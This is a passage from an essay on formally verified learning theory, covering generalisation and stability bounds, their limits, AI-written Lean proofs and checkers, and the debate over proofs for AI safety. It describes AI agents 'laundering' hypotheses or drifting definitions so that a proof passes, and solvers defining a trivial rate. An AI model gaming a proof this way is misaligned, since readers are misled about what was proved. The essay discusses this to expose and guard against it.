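where KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) for models drawn from Q. Suppose P gives equal probability to all settings of 1,000 sixteen-bit weights, and the last 8 bits of each weight barely affect the training error. If Q fixes the first 8 bits and draws the rest at random, KL(Q‖P) is 8000·ln 2, and the margin for 60,000 examples falls from 0.30 to 0.22.

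*Formal Learning Theory Kernel* is a Lean project with 354 theorems that also covers the fundamental theorem. It contains a weaker bound for finite classes, which uses the average of ln(1/P) instead of KL(Q‖P). The sharper version has not yet been formalised, according to the project's page *PAC-Bayes Bounds*. In the example, the weaker bound stays at 0.30 however many bits Q randomises. *FormalSLT*, another Lean library, has bounds that use KL(Q‖P) itself, including for infinite classes. One of them holds simultaneously for all sample sizes of two or more, so a user can keep checking it as data arrive.

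### Stability of SGD

Another approach is to analyze the training algorithm instead of the class of models. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the average loss on any example by at most ε. The average training loss is the loss on an example the model has trained on, and the true loss is the loss on one it has not. Swapping these two examples turns one case into the other and changes only one training example, so for an ε-uniformly stable algorithm the two losses differ by at most ε on average.

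Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that SGD is stable. For a convex L-smooth loss, run SGD on two sets of n examples that differ in one place, and let both runs draw the same position at every step. With probability 1 − 1/n they see the same example, and a step of at most 2/L then does not move them further apart. Otherwise the distance grows by at most 2αG, where α is the step size and G bounds the length of the gradient. On average, the two final losses therefore differ by at most

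(2G²/n) · (sum of the step sizes)

With G = 1, n = 60,000 and a constant step size of 0.1, the bound is 0.2 after one pass over the data and 1 after five, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. The bound stays small only if the sum of the step sizes is small, but the Robbins-Monro conditions used in convergence theorems require that sum to be infinite.

*Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2017) verified Hardt's result for two versions of SGD in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for programs that use randomness. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (2019) simplified the proof to a single condition that holds at every pass through the loop. Unlike the bound for finite classes, a stability bound depends on the training code. Bagnall and Stewart point out that applying such a bound to TensorFlow would require proving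 that its core libraries are stable.

### What has been checked

Some new results are also starting to appear with Lean proofs. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) bounds the error of a learner that chooses among several labels, with a margin that shrinks when the best model in the class makes few mistakes. Lean has checked the main steps of this bound and all of a matching lower bound, which holds even when the class is known to contain the best possible classifier.

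| Work | Proof assistant | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagnall and Stewart | Coq | finitely many models, some axioms | bounds from training and test error |
| Tassarotti and colleagues | Lean | labels follow a threshold | sample size for decision stumps |
| Sonoda and colleagues | Lean | bounded functions, countable class or continuous dependence on parameters | Rademacher bounds |
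| Zhang and colleagues | Lean | normally distributed noise | rates for regression |
| *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* | Lean | measurability conditions | fundamental theorem, PAC-Bayes for finite classes |
| *FormalSLT* | Lean | vary by theorem | VC, Rademacher and PAC-Bayes bounds |
| Barthe and colleagues | EasyCrypt | conditions on the loss and step sizes | stability of SGD |

Most of these theorems assume independent examples, but the regression theorem treats the inputs as fixed, and parts of *FormalSLT* cover data that depend on earlier data. The stability theorem holds for any two training sets that differ in one example, so independence matters only when the theorem is used to bound the error on new data. The theorems are correct, but their bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks.

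## Why no such bound guarantees performance on unseen data

A convergence theorem cannot settle how a network answers new inputs, because two settings of the parameters with the same training loss can answer them differently. Take the small ReLU network

N(x) = a·relu(x) + b·relu(−x)

and train it with squared error on two examples, x = 1 with correct answer 1 and x = 2 with correct answer 2. Both inputs are positive, so relu(−x) is zero and b has no effect on the loss, which is 5(a − 1)²/2. Gradient descent with a small enough step brings a to 1 and leaves b where it started. The loss is convex and smooth, and the iterates converge to a global minimum. But the network's answer at x = −1 is b, which is whatever random number the program drew before training began.

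This does no harm if all future inputs are positive. Any guarantee about new data therefore needs an assumption about where the data come from.

### Networks that fit random labels

Large networks can also fit arbitrary labels on real data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, first with the correct labels and then with random ones, using the same training settings.

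| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time on average. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1000 classes.

Both CIFAR-10 runs fit their training data perfectly, so a theorem about training error gives the same result for both. So does a generalisation bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples. Randomly labelled images are also independent draws from a distribution, one in which image and label are unrelated, so the bound must hold for them too. With random labels, the true error exceeds the training error by 90 percentage points, so the bound must allow a gap of that size for the correct labels as well, which makes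 it useless. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity have this problem because Rademacher complexity measures how well a class fits random signs.

The two runs differ in their data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a simple class could not fit random labels, so if training only ever used a small, simple part of the class, the second run should have ended with a high training error. Regularisation does not explain why the results differ either. Weight decay and random cropping together raised the test accuracy on correct labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

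### No free lunch

Suppose there are only four possible inputs, A, B, C and D, each labelled 0 or 1. A learning program is given the labels of A and B and has to predict those of C and D. Four labellings of the inputs agree with those two labels. Whatever the program predicts, it gets both predictions right in one of the four, one right in two, and none right in the last, so its average accuracy on the unseen inputs is ½. The same holds for every other learning program, including one that predicts the opposite of what its data suggest. No-free-lunch theorems extend this to any finite number of inputs.

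The average gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings of a large data set have no pattern. One way to make this precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 bits, so of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1000 images with 0 or 1, fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ can be produced by a program that short. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about are among these rare exceptions, and that neural networks are biased towards the kind of structure these problems share.

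That seems right, and it removes most of the theorem's practical force. But it is hard to turn into a hypothesis for a proof, because "real data have structure" is too vague to check and no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. One can only prove an upper bound on it by writing down a short description, as the most successful bounds for large networks do.

### Where uniform convergence fails

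Finite-class and Rademacher bounds rely on uniform convergence, which limits the gap between sample error and true error for all models in a class at once. If the class of all networks is too large, one could try restricting it to the models that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed a problem on which even this restriction fails.

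Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, with n the number of training examples. The second consists of D random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D. A linear model starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example, to increase y(w·x). This gives the weights

w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = y₁z₁ + … + y_nz_n

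where z_i is the random part of the i-th example. The model is right when y(w·x) is positive. The first part always contributes 2n·2·‖u‖² = 4 to this score. On a new input, the random part contributes a number with mean 0 and variance about 1024n/D, or 0.1 if D = 10,000n. On a training input it contributes about 32, because w₂ contains that input's own random part.

| Input | First part | Random part | Score |
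|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with the random part negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The model is almost always right on new data, yet it misclassifies every training example once the random part is negated. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the negated data set was just as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may disregard some unlikely data sets, say a quarter of them by probability, but it must disregard the same ones for every model. For at least half of all data sets, then, neither the set nor its negated copy is disregarded. The model trained on such a set has a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on the negated copy, so the bound has to be close to 1.

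Nagarajan and Kolter found the same thing when they trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all of them wrong, even when it had trained on about 60,000 points.

The theorem applies to bounds that limit the gap in both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds usually limit it in only one direction, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that they fail here too. A bound can still succeed for a modified model, because setting w₂ to zero leaves a model with few parameters that is just as accurate. The result also does not cover training with weight decay.

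The linear problem is artificial, but published bounds have a related problem on MNIST. For five-layer networks trained on one example at a time, the test error shrank roughly as n^(−0.43), while several bounds grew roughly as n^0.68. Ten times as much data divided the test error by 2.7 but multiplied those bounds by almost 5. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

### Estimating the error from the training data alone

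*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) shows that no formula using only the training data and the learned model can accurately estimate the model's true error in general. Suppose a class of models can label d inputs in every possible way, all d inputs are equally likely, and the training set contains half of them. A model that fits the training set may be exactly right, with a true error of 0. Or its answers on the other inputs may be arbitrary, in which case it gets about half of those wrong and has a true error of about ¼. The training data and the model can look the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least about ⅛ in one of them. The paper proves this for every class whose VC dimension is large and at least twice the number of training examples.

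Knowing the training algorithm helps, but there is a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how accurately its error can be estimated. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model is easy to assess, because its training error is an unbiased estimate of its true error, but it learns nothing. For one problem with 11 classes, if an algorithm learns part of the class well, no formula can estimate its true error to within 0.45 on every distribution with a probability of more than about 0.6, whereas a coin flip between the two possible values succeeds with a probability of 0.5.

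These limits apply to formulas that must be accurate for all data, or for all data and algorithms, so a bound can still be tight for a particular network on particular images. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover, and recommend that future bounds state the data or algorithms for which they are meant to be tight. In practice, even the direction of a measure's trend can be unreliable. Zhang and Louis (2025) report in *Position* that a minor change to the learning rate that hardly affects performance can make a widely used measure rise with more data instead of falling.

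### Bounds that are better than guessing

The best counterargument is a bound that is informative for a real network. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained one by replacing the trained network with a random one. They started from the weights SGD had found, added normally distributed noise to each, and then adjusted the weights and the amounts of noise to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the distribution P on the random initial weights. If the loss is flat around the solution, a lot of noise can be added to the weights without raising the loss much, which keeps KL(Q‖P) small.

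Their networks were trained on 55,000 images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the randomised version had a training error of 2.8% and a KL(Q‖P) of 5144. The PAC-Bayes formula in the previous section gives a margin of about √(5144/110,000) ≈ 0.22. Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version of the theorem, which bounds the true error by 16.1%. For networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds were between 16% and 22%, while the actual error of the randomised networks was about 3%. With random labels, KL(Q‖P) rose to 201,131 and the margin alone was 1.35. That bound is vacuous, as it should be, so the method distinguishes correct labels from random ones.

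Compression bounds apply to a single network. They give each model a prior probability of roughly 2^(−C), where C is the length in bits of a file that describes it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

true loss ≤ training loss + Δ·√((C·ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where Δ is the range of the loss. The proof is the union bound with unequal shares, so that a model with a short description gets more of the failure probability δ. Bagnall and Stewart's Coq theorem is the case in which all shares are equal. The formula assumes independent examples but no structure in the data. If the data had none, no model with a short file would have a low training loss.

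Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied this to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They treated whole documents as the independent examples. To keep the file short, they trained only a small list of numbers and used fixed random matrices to expand it into changes to the initial weights. The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word). This loss grows without limit as p approaches 0, so to cap it they mixed a small share of uniform guessing into the predictions.

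| Bits per token | Compressed GPT-2 | Ordinary GPT-2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved bound | 12.12 | 70.76 | |
| Loss | 10.53 | 4.35 | 15.62 |

The useful guarantee applies to the much worse model, which often writes ungrammatical text. The bound on the share of next tokens it gets wrong is 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for guessing.

A data set has far more tokens than documents. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used the tokens as the examples, with a version of Hoeffding's inequality that lets each term depend on the earlier ones. Their bounds are non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. They require no change to pretraining, only rounding the finished weights to between 2 and 4 bits each. At 2 bits each, the 70 billion weights take up 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens of text,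 the square root in the formula is then about 0.2.

For each context in the training text, the theorem bounds the expected loss if the next token were drawn again. It does not cover contexts absent from the training text, which are the ones a user is likely to type.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bound by using the fact that the losses of good models vary little. It gives an estimate for a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3-bit weights and a vocabulary of 50,000. The bound is about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2 (a nat is 1.44 bits), while guessing gives a loss of about 11. The training loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and the bound corresponds to choosing among about 45. For Pythia models with 4-bit weights, the bound improved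 as the models grew. It is likewise restricted to training contexts, and it concerns the prediction of existing text rather than the quality of what a model writes.

The newest result, in Zhu, Alur and Kang's *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), comes much closer to measured performance. It concerns models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. Zhu, Alur and Kang started from Qwen3.5-4B and trained a "teacher", then a "student" that imitates the teacher through a tiny, coarsely rounded update to the original weights. Only the update counts towards C. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance. An ordinary low-rank update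 to the same model gave only vacuous bounds.

The proof assumes that the original model was fixed before the practice problems were drawn. This assumption fails if the model's pretraining data contained some of those problems, which is hard to rule out for problems collected from the web.

Held-out data still give stronger guarantees in general, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) notes for neural networks. Their advantage is largest for uncompressed models.

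### Stability and step sizes

The stability bound of Moritz Hardt and colleagues for convex losses is (2G²/n) times the sum of the step sizes. It can stay small over a long run even if the step sizes meet the Robbins-Monro conditions. With steps of 1/k, the sum is only about 14 after a million steps, so the bound for G = 1 and n = 60,000 is about 0.0005. But such short steps also make training very slow.

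For non-convex losses the argument is weaker, because a step can increase the distance between two runs. If the loss is L-smooth, each step multiplies that distance by up to 1 + αL. With L = 10 and a constant step size of α = 0.01, a difference of one millionth can grow to 1 in 145 steps. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed that the k-th step size is at most c/k for some constant c, so that the distance after K steps grows at most like K^(cL) instead of exponentially. According to Zhang and colleagues, the theorem still allows only a few passes over the data.

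Uniform stability has to hold for every possible data set, including one with random labels. When the network fitted random labels, its true error exceeded its training error by 90 percentage points, so this kind of training can be ε-uniformly stable only if ε is about 0.9 or more. A useful theorem would need a weaker form of stability that takes the labels into account.

For a uniformly stable algorithm with a loss between 0 and 1, the older bound that holds with probability 1 − δ was proportional to (ε + 1/n)√(n·ln(1/δ)). Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced it to √((ε + 1/n)·ln(1/δ)). With n = 60,000, ε = 1/√n and δ = 0.01, these expressions are about 2.2 and 0.14. Later work reduced the bound to roughly ε + 1/√n, and Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that it cannot be improved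 except by logarithmic factors.

### What a tight bound would still leave out

Even a bound that was as good as a test set and showed that a network's true error is at most 2% would depend on the examples being independent. If 10,000 test images consist of 100 frames from each of 100 videos, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a cautious user should count each video as one example. The margin at 99% confidence is then 0.15 instead of 0.015.

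Such a bound would also depend on future data coming from the same distribution. If a fifth of the cases in use are of a kind absent from the data, the network can get all of them wrong, and the true error can exceed 20%. The network at the start of this section gets all negative inputs wrong unless b happens to be right. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail under such a shift unless someone has labelled data from the new source. With such data, the length of the file no longer matters, because the model did not depend on the new data. A thousand new problems with 64 attempts at each give a margin of about 0.05 at 95% confidence. But this is a new test, and someone has to repeat it whenever the source changes.

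The third omission is where the errors fall, because the true error is an average. A classifier with an error of 0.1% could be wrong about every patient who has a disease that affects one in a thousand. Nagarajan and Kolter's sphere network had a low test error and still failed on tens of thousands of specific points. Tests can rule out frequent failures, but ruling out rare ones takes many more tests. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, one needs about 3 million independent tests without a failure, since (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ must fall below 0.05. Even that result gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for failures instead of drawing inputs at random.

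### Proofs about one trained network

If a task has an exact definition, one can prove a trained network's accuracy without sampling. The simplest way is to run the network on every input. A network that must find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. With twenty numbers there are about 10³⁶, far too many to try.

A compact proof replaces most of these runs with knowledge of how the network works, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability get by studying its internal computations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation of the network and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy is lower but still valid.

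*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. These transformers had a single attention layer and none of the other layers that language models use. More detailed explanations of the network allowed shorter proofs, and more faithful ones gave tighter bounds. The proof was hard to shorten significantly for the part of the network that determines how the attended number affects the output.

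The main obstacle was what the paper calls structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and the proof has to assume that the unexplained remainder has the worst possible effect. These worst cases accumulate from step to step, much as they do in the proved float32 bounds for lean4-mlir. The paper suggests replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which would give tighter numbers but no guarantee.

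Larger networks would make the remainder harder to control, and most tasks lack the exact definition that the method requires. When the task is to find the largest number in a list, a simple formula describes both the possible inputs and the correct answers. Nobody has such a formula for photographs of dogs, so a proof about a dog classifier would again have to rely on a sample of labelled pictures.

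## Who writes the proofs and who checks what they say

Writing formal proofs used to take so much labour that few people tried. The proofs of convergence and accuracy for the verified Jacobi method took five person-months. AI systems now write much larger proofs in weeks, and it is often harder to decide whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted.

### Cheap proofs

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the AI model Claude in about six weeks. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof very likely correct but said that no human understands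 it yet.

Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, reportedly cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel. In a public benchmark, Lean's official checker verifies the formal version in about 11 minutes of processor time.

Routine formal work also now takes people less time. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated the 1,276 statements of a programming textbook into Lean and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on six statements that the models could not handle. The company estimates that the whole job would have taken people almost three years.

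### Formalising published convergence proofs

*ProofLoom* tested AI agents on fifteen tasks. In each, the agents received a published optimisation algorithm, a theorem about it and the printed proof, and had to write all three in Lean. Ten tasks came from a 2020 textbook by Guanghui Lan and five from research papers. Every competing system used the same model, GPT-5.5, and had up to 48 hours per task.

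ProofLoom works backwards from the final theorem. One agent splits the printed proof into intermediate claims, a second proves them in Lean, and a third compares the result with the printed argument. If the proof stalls because the formal model of the algorithm lacks something, another agent proposes a change to the model. An agent called Judge then compares the change with the source. The new model may include only the source's assumptions, and the agents must prove every result derived in the source. Finished lemmas go into a library for later tasks.

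The assumption that gradient estimates are unbiased is one difficulty in these proofs. A source may assume that the estimate is right on average at every fixed w and then apply this at w_k, which can fail because w_k depends on earlier samples. For example, take the loss w²/2 and the estimate w + Z, where the program draws Z = 1 or Z = −1 with equal probability once and reuses it at every step. The estimate equals the true gradient w on average at any fixed w, but with suitable step sizes SGD converges to −Z, where the gradient has length 1. The formal model must therefore specify how the program draws its samples. One of Lan's theorems has this gap if one reads its assumptions literally.

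Human experts rated the results from 1 to 7, and a proof that assumed its central step could score at most 5. ProofLoom averaged 6.3 on the textbook tasks and 6.4 on the research papers, while the best competitor averaged 4.9 and 5.0. The comparison favours ProofLoom somewhat because it could use the library it had built from earlier tasks.

Its developers also collected 43 points where a proof had got stuck and ran the system on them with and without some of its agents.

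| System | Right diagnosis and repair | Unfinished | Wrong repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 33 | 9 | 1 |
| Without Judge | 29 | 8 | 6 |
| Without the planning and auditing agents | 29 | 13 | 1 |

One proof needed a table of stored gradients to be correct at the start. The complete system made this condition explicit and proved that every update preserved it. Without Judge, the system also added a restriction to the theorem that did not follow from the source's assumptions. But Judge is a language model, and the paper warns that repeated errors of judgment can still make a theorem differ from its source.

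### Errors in the printed proofs

ProofLoom's 33 completed formalisations contain about 490,000 lines of Lean and no *sorry*. They also exposed 28 errors or gaps in the published sources, three of which the authors had already corrected. Most of the 28 concern a step, a formula or a missing assumption, and need not make the final theorem false.

A corollary in Lan's book omits a factor. On one small example, it bounds the expected gap by 57, but the true value is about 68. The theorem behind the corollary still holds on that example, where its bound is 103.

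Another error is in the proof of a generalisation bound for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. The theorem assumes that random noise of a certain size, added to the parameters, does not lower the average loss. The proof then uses the assumption for smaller noise. Consider the loss

0.5 − 0.2·cos x + 0.1·cos 2x

which is 0.4 at x = 0. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation 2 raises the average to 0.473, so the assumption holds. With the smaller standard deviation that the proof uses, about 0.75, the average falls to 0.382. The repair is to assume the condition at the smaller size.

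The published proof for MARS, an optimiser for large models, leaves out a clipping step that the algorithm performs. Reddi, Kale and Kumar proposed AMSGrad as a repair for Adam, but their first proof for it had an unsupported step, which they later corrected.

### Finding new methods

AI can also help find algorithms along with their proofs. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) describes AutoOPT, which searches for the gradient method with the best worst-case guarantee on a given class of functions.

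The class contains infinitely many functions, but a run of N steps depends only on the values and gradients at the points it visits. For smooth convex functions, a finite list of inequalities determines exactly which values and gradients are possible, so a computer can find the worst case. It can also find weights for the inequalities so that their weighted sum proves the bound, much as summing K copies of the descent inequality proves the bound for gradient descent. AutoOPT searches for the step sizes and the weights together, so each numerical solution contains both a method and a proof for one value of N.

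A language model then looks for formulas that fit these numbers for every N and turns them into a conventional proof. AutoOPT treats the formulas as guesses until Lean checks the proof. Finally, the researchers confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in their paper. They ran most of this on a laptop with a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription.

One result is a new method for L-smooth convex functions with the guarantee

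‖∇f(x_N)‖² ≤ ϖ⁴L²‖x₀ − x*‖²/(N + 1)⁴

where x* is a minimum and ϖ ≈ 2.622 is a constant from the geometry of a figure-eight curve. With L = 10 and a start at distance 1 from the minimum, the gradient is at most 0.007 long after 99 steps. The previous best guarantee was about 1.35 times larger.

The other result gives exact formulas for a method that researchers had known only as lists of numbers. For strongly convex losses with curvature between μ and L, it guarantees

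f(x_N) − f* ≤ 4(1 − √(μ/L))^(2N)·(f(x₀) − f*)

If L/μ = 100, the gap shrinks a thousandfold in 40 steps, whereas the gradient descent bound (1 − μ/L)^k takes almost 700 steps to shrink as much. Both new theorems require convexity, so neither applies to the loss of a multi-layer network.

### Scores on FormalML

*FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller skill, filling gaps in a proof that a person has outlined. The benchmark is unrelated to IBM's Rocq library of the same name. Its 4,937 problems, 2,907 on optimisation and 2,030 on probability, come from proofs in Optlib and in Sonoda and colleagues' library on generalisation.

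| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Lean's standard automatic tactics, combined | 48.7% |
| Best model, one attempt | 27.0% |
| Best model, 32 attempts | 63.2% |

The best model, STP, solved only 33% of the problems with five-line proofs in 128 attempts. These published scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters and dated from 2025 or earlier, whereas the general-purpose model behind ProofLoom completes whole convergence proofs.

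### Theorems that assume the hard part

An AI agent under pressure to finish a proof can add the missing step to the theorem's assumptions. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, call this hypothesis laundering. A crude example would be a theorem that gradient descent drives the gradient to zero, with the assumption that

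‖∇f(w₀)‖² + ‖∇f(w₁)‖² + … < ∞

The proof takes one line because it assumes that the sum converges, and the terms of a convergent sum always tend to zero. The descent lemma should have been used to prove that the sum converges. People also assume what they need to prove. For example, the first version of the neural tangent kernel proof assumed the bound on how far the neurons move.

The assumption can also be part of a definition, a problem Wei and colleagues call definition drift. Someone could define a "regular" loss as one on which gradient descent converges, then prove that gradient descent converges on every regular loss. A reader who sees only the theorem would probably take "regular" for a mild technical condition.

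A list of axioms reveals neither problem, because an assumption in a theorem or a definition is not an axiom. Wei and colleagues therefore use an auditing agent to check each assumption and definition. The agent must either quote the source passage that states or implies it or explain why Lean requires it, and it rejects any for which it can do neither.

Assumptions that contradict each other, such as the earlier pair of strong convexity and a bounded gradient, need another test. A good test is to apply the theorem to an example, which is impossible if no loss meets the assumptions. The example should resemble the intended use, because a linear loss would not expose a condition that only linear losses satisfy.

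Even proofs written in good faith can hide assumptions in phrases such as "under the usual regularity conditions". Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, formalised five classical results in statistics and counted 32 mathematical conditions. The sources stated 22 of them and left nine implicit. The last was a gap in a proof that used the law of large numbers at a point that depended on the data, although the version it relied on covers only points fixed in advance. SGD proofs have the same kind of gap when they assume unbiased gradients only at fixed parameters. Coretto concludes that a theorist's job is moving from writing the steps of a proof to stating the claim and reading its assumptions.

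### Fixing the statement in advance

The Riemann proof had an advantage here because other people had already written the statement it had to prove. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported adding that statement to Mathlib. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), reviewers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A reader can therefore know what the 17 million lines prove by reading one short definition and the definitions it uses.

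Lean's *Comparator* does this kind of check. The user writes a trusted file that contains the theorem with *sorry* in place of the proof. The solver submits a second file with the same theorem and a proof. The tool checks that every term in the statement has the same meaning in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. AutoOPT makes a similar comparison before human review.

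The method is less secure if the solver is allowed to fill in part of the statement. Suppose the user asks for a function r such that f(w_K) − f* ≤ r(K) for every loss in some class. The solver can define r(K) as the largest gap in the class after K steps. The theorem is then true but doesn't show how fast the learning algorithm converges. Lean's documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

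Independent checkers protect against bugs in the kernel, but not against errors in the statement being proved. Lean has a public arena that tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In late 2026 it listed 36 checkers, including variants, written in languages including Rust and COBOL. Nine of them accepted at least one of 97 invalid proofs. The official checker and nanoda, an independent checker that accepted the Riemann proof, rejected all 97.

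Few convergence theorems have a statement that everyone already accepts. Mathlib has no standard definition of a training algorithm with its sampling, step sizes and stopping rule, so whoever formalises the proof usually has to define these too. This makes an independent reading more important than it was for the Riemann hypothesis.

### A checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean's check confirms that the theorem is true, but the submitted argument is still wrong.

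They found milder differences in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes release. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean lemma needs m + 5. This does not affect the final theorem, which Lean has checked, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the paper's stronger lemma, which Lean has not checked. For the same reason, anyone who takes a step size or a rate from an optimisation paper should first check that it appears in the formal statement.

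### Why software is harder to specify

Someone has to write a new specification for almost every program, whereas the rules of mathematics have long been settled. Cade Metz of *The New York Times* reports that start-ups hope to use AI to verify software in hours or days, a task that would take experts years. But the software's designers must first define how it should behave, and they cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

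Obvious specifications often leave something out. If a sorting program only has to return its items in order, it can return an empty list. A training program that only has to end with a loss no higher than its starting loss can do nothing. A convergence theorem rules out doing nothing, but it doesn't show that the program reads the right file, saves its parameters correctly or resumes properly after a crash.

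A specification is easier to write when a trusted original program exists. Theorem Labs could generate the specifications for its 1,276 translations automatically, because each new version only had to match the old one. Rewriting a training routine to run faster is similar, since the new routine should compute what the old one did.

### The dispute over AI safety

The same difficulty is central to a dispute about whether proofs could make powerful AI safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in a 2023 paper that proofs could do this. Under their proposal, AI would write both the programs and the proofs, and people would need to trust only a small proof checker, not the AI.

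Andrew Dickson argued against this in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. A proof concerns a mathematical model, but the harms people fear occur in the physical world. Proving that a piece of DNA is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of its effects on human bodies, and nobody has one. Even with a good model, one would have to measure the state of the world precisely enough to apply it. A proof supplied with a machine also does not show that the machine is running the verified program, so someone would have to inspect it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer known for work on automated testing, has likewise argued that the most important safety properties cannot be specified or modelled.

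Omohundro and Tegmark reply that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they need not prove things about systems as they find them. For example, nobody has to predict what every DNA sequence would do if the synthesis machine makes only sequences with a valid digital signature. That restriction is a property of the machine's software, and its designers can state it exactly. Hardware that erases its keys when someone opens it could make the software harder to replace.

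This reply works for many useful properties, but it still depends on people and hardware. A signature shows that someone approved the sequence, but that person can be wrong about whether it is harmless. The hardware also has to behave as its model assumes. Comparator's designers kept the trusted part small and listed their assumptions, as Omohundro and Tegmark would recommend. One assumption is that a sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, works correctly, but the sandbox had a known vulnerability, and the instructions include a workaround for it.

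The 2026 proofs weaken the objection that formal verification takes too much work, but not Dickson's main objection, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a model of the world more accurate.

### What this means for convergence proofs

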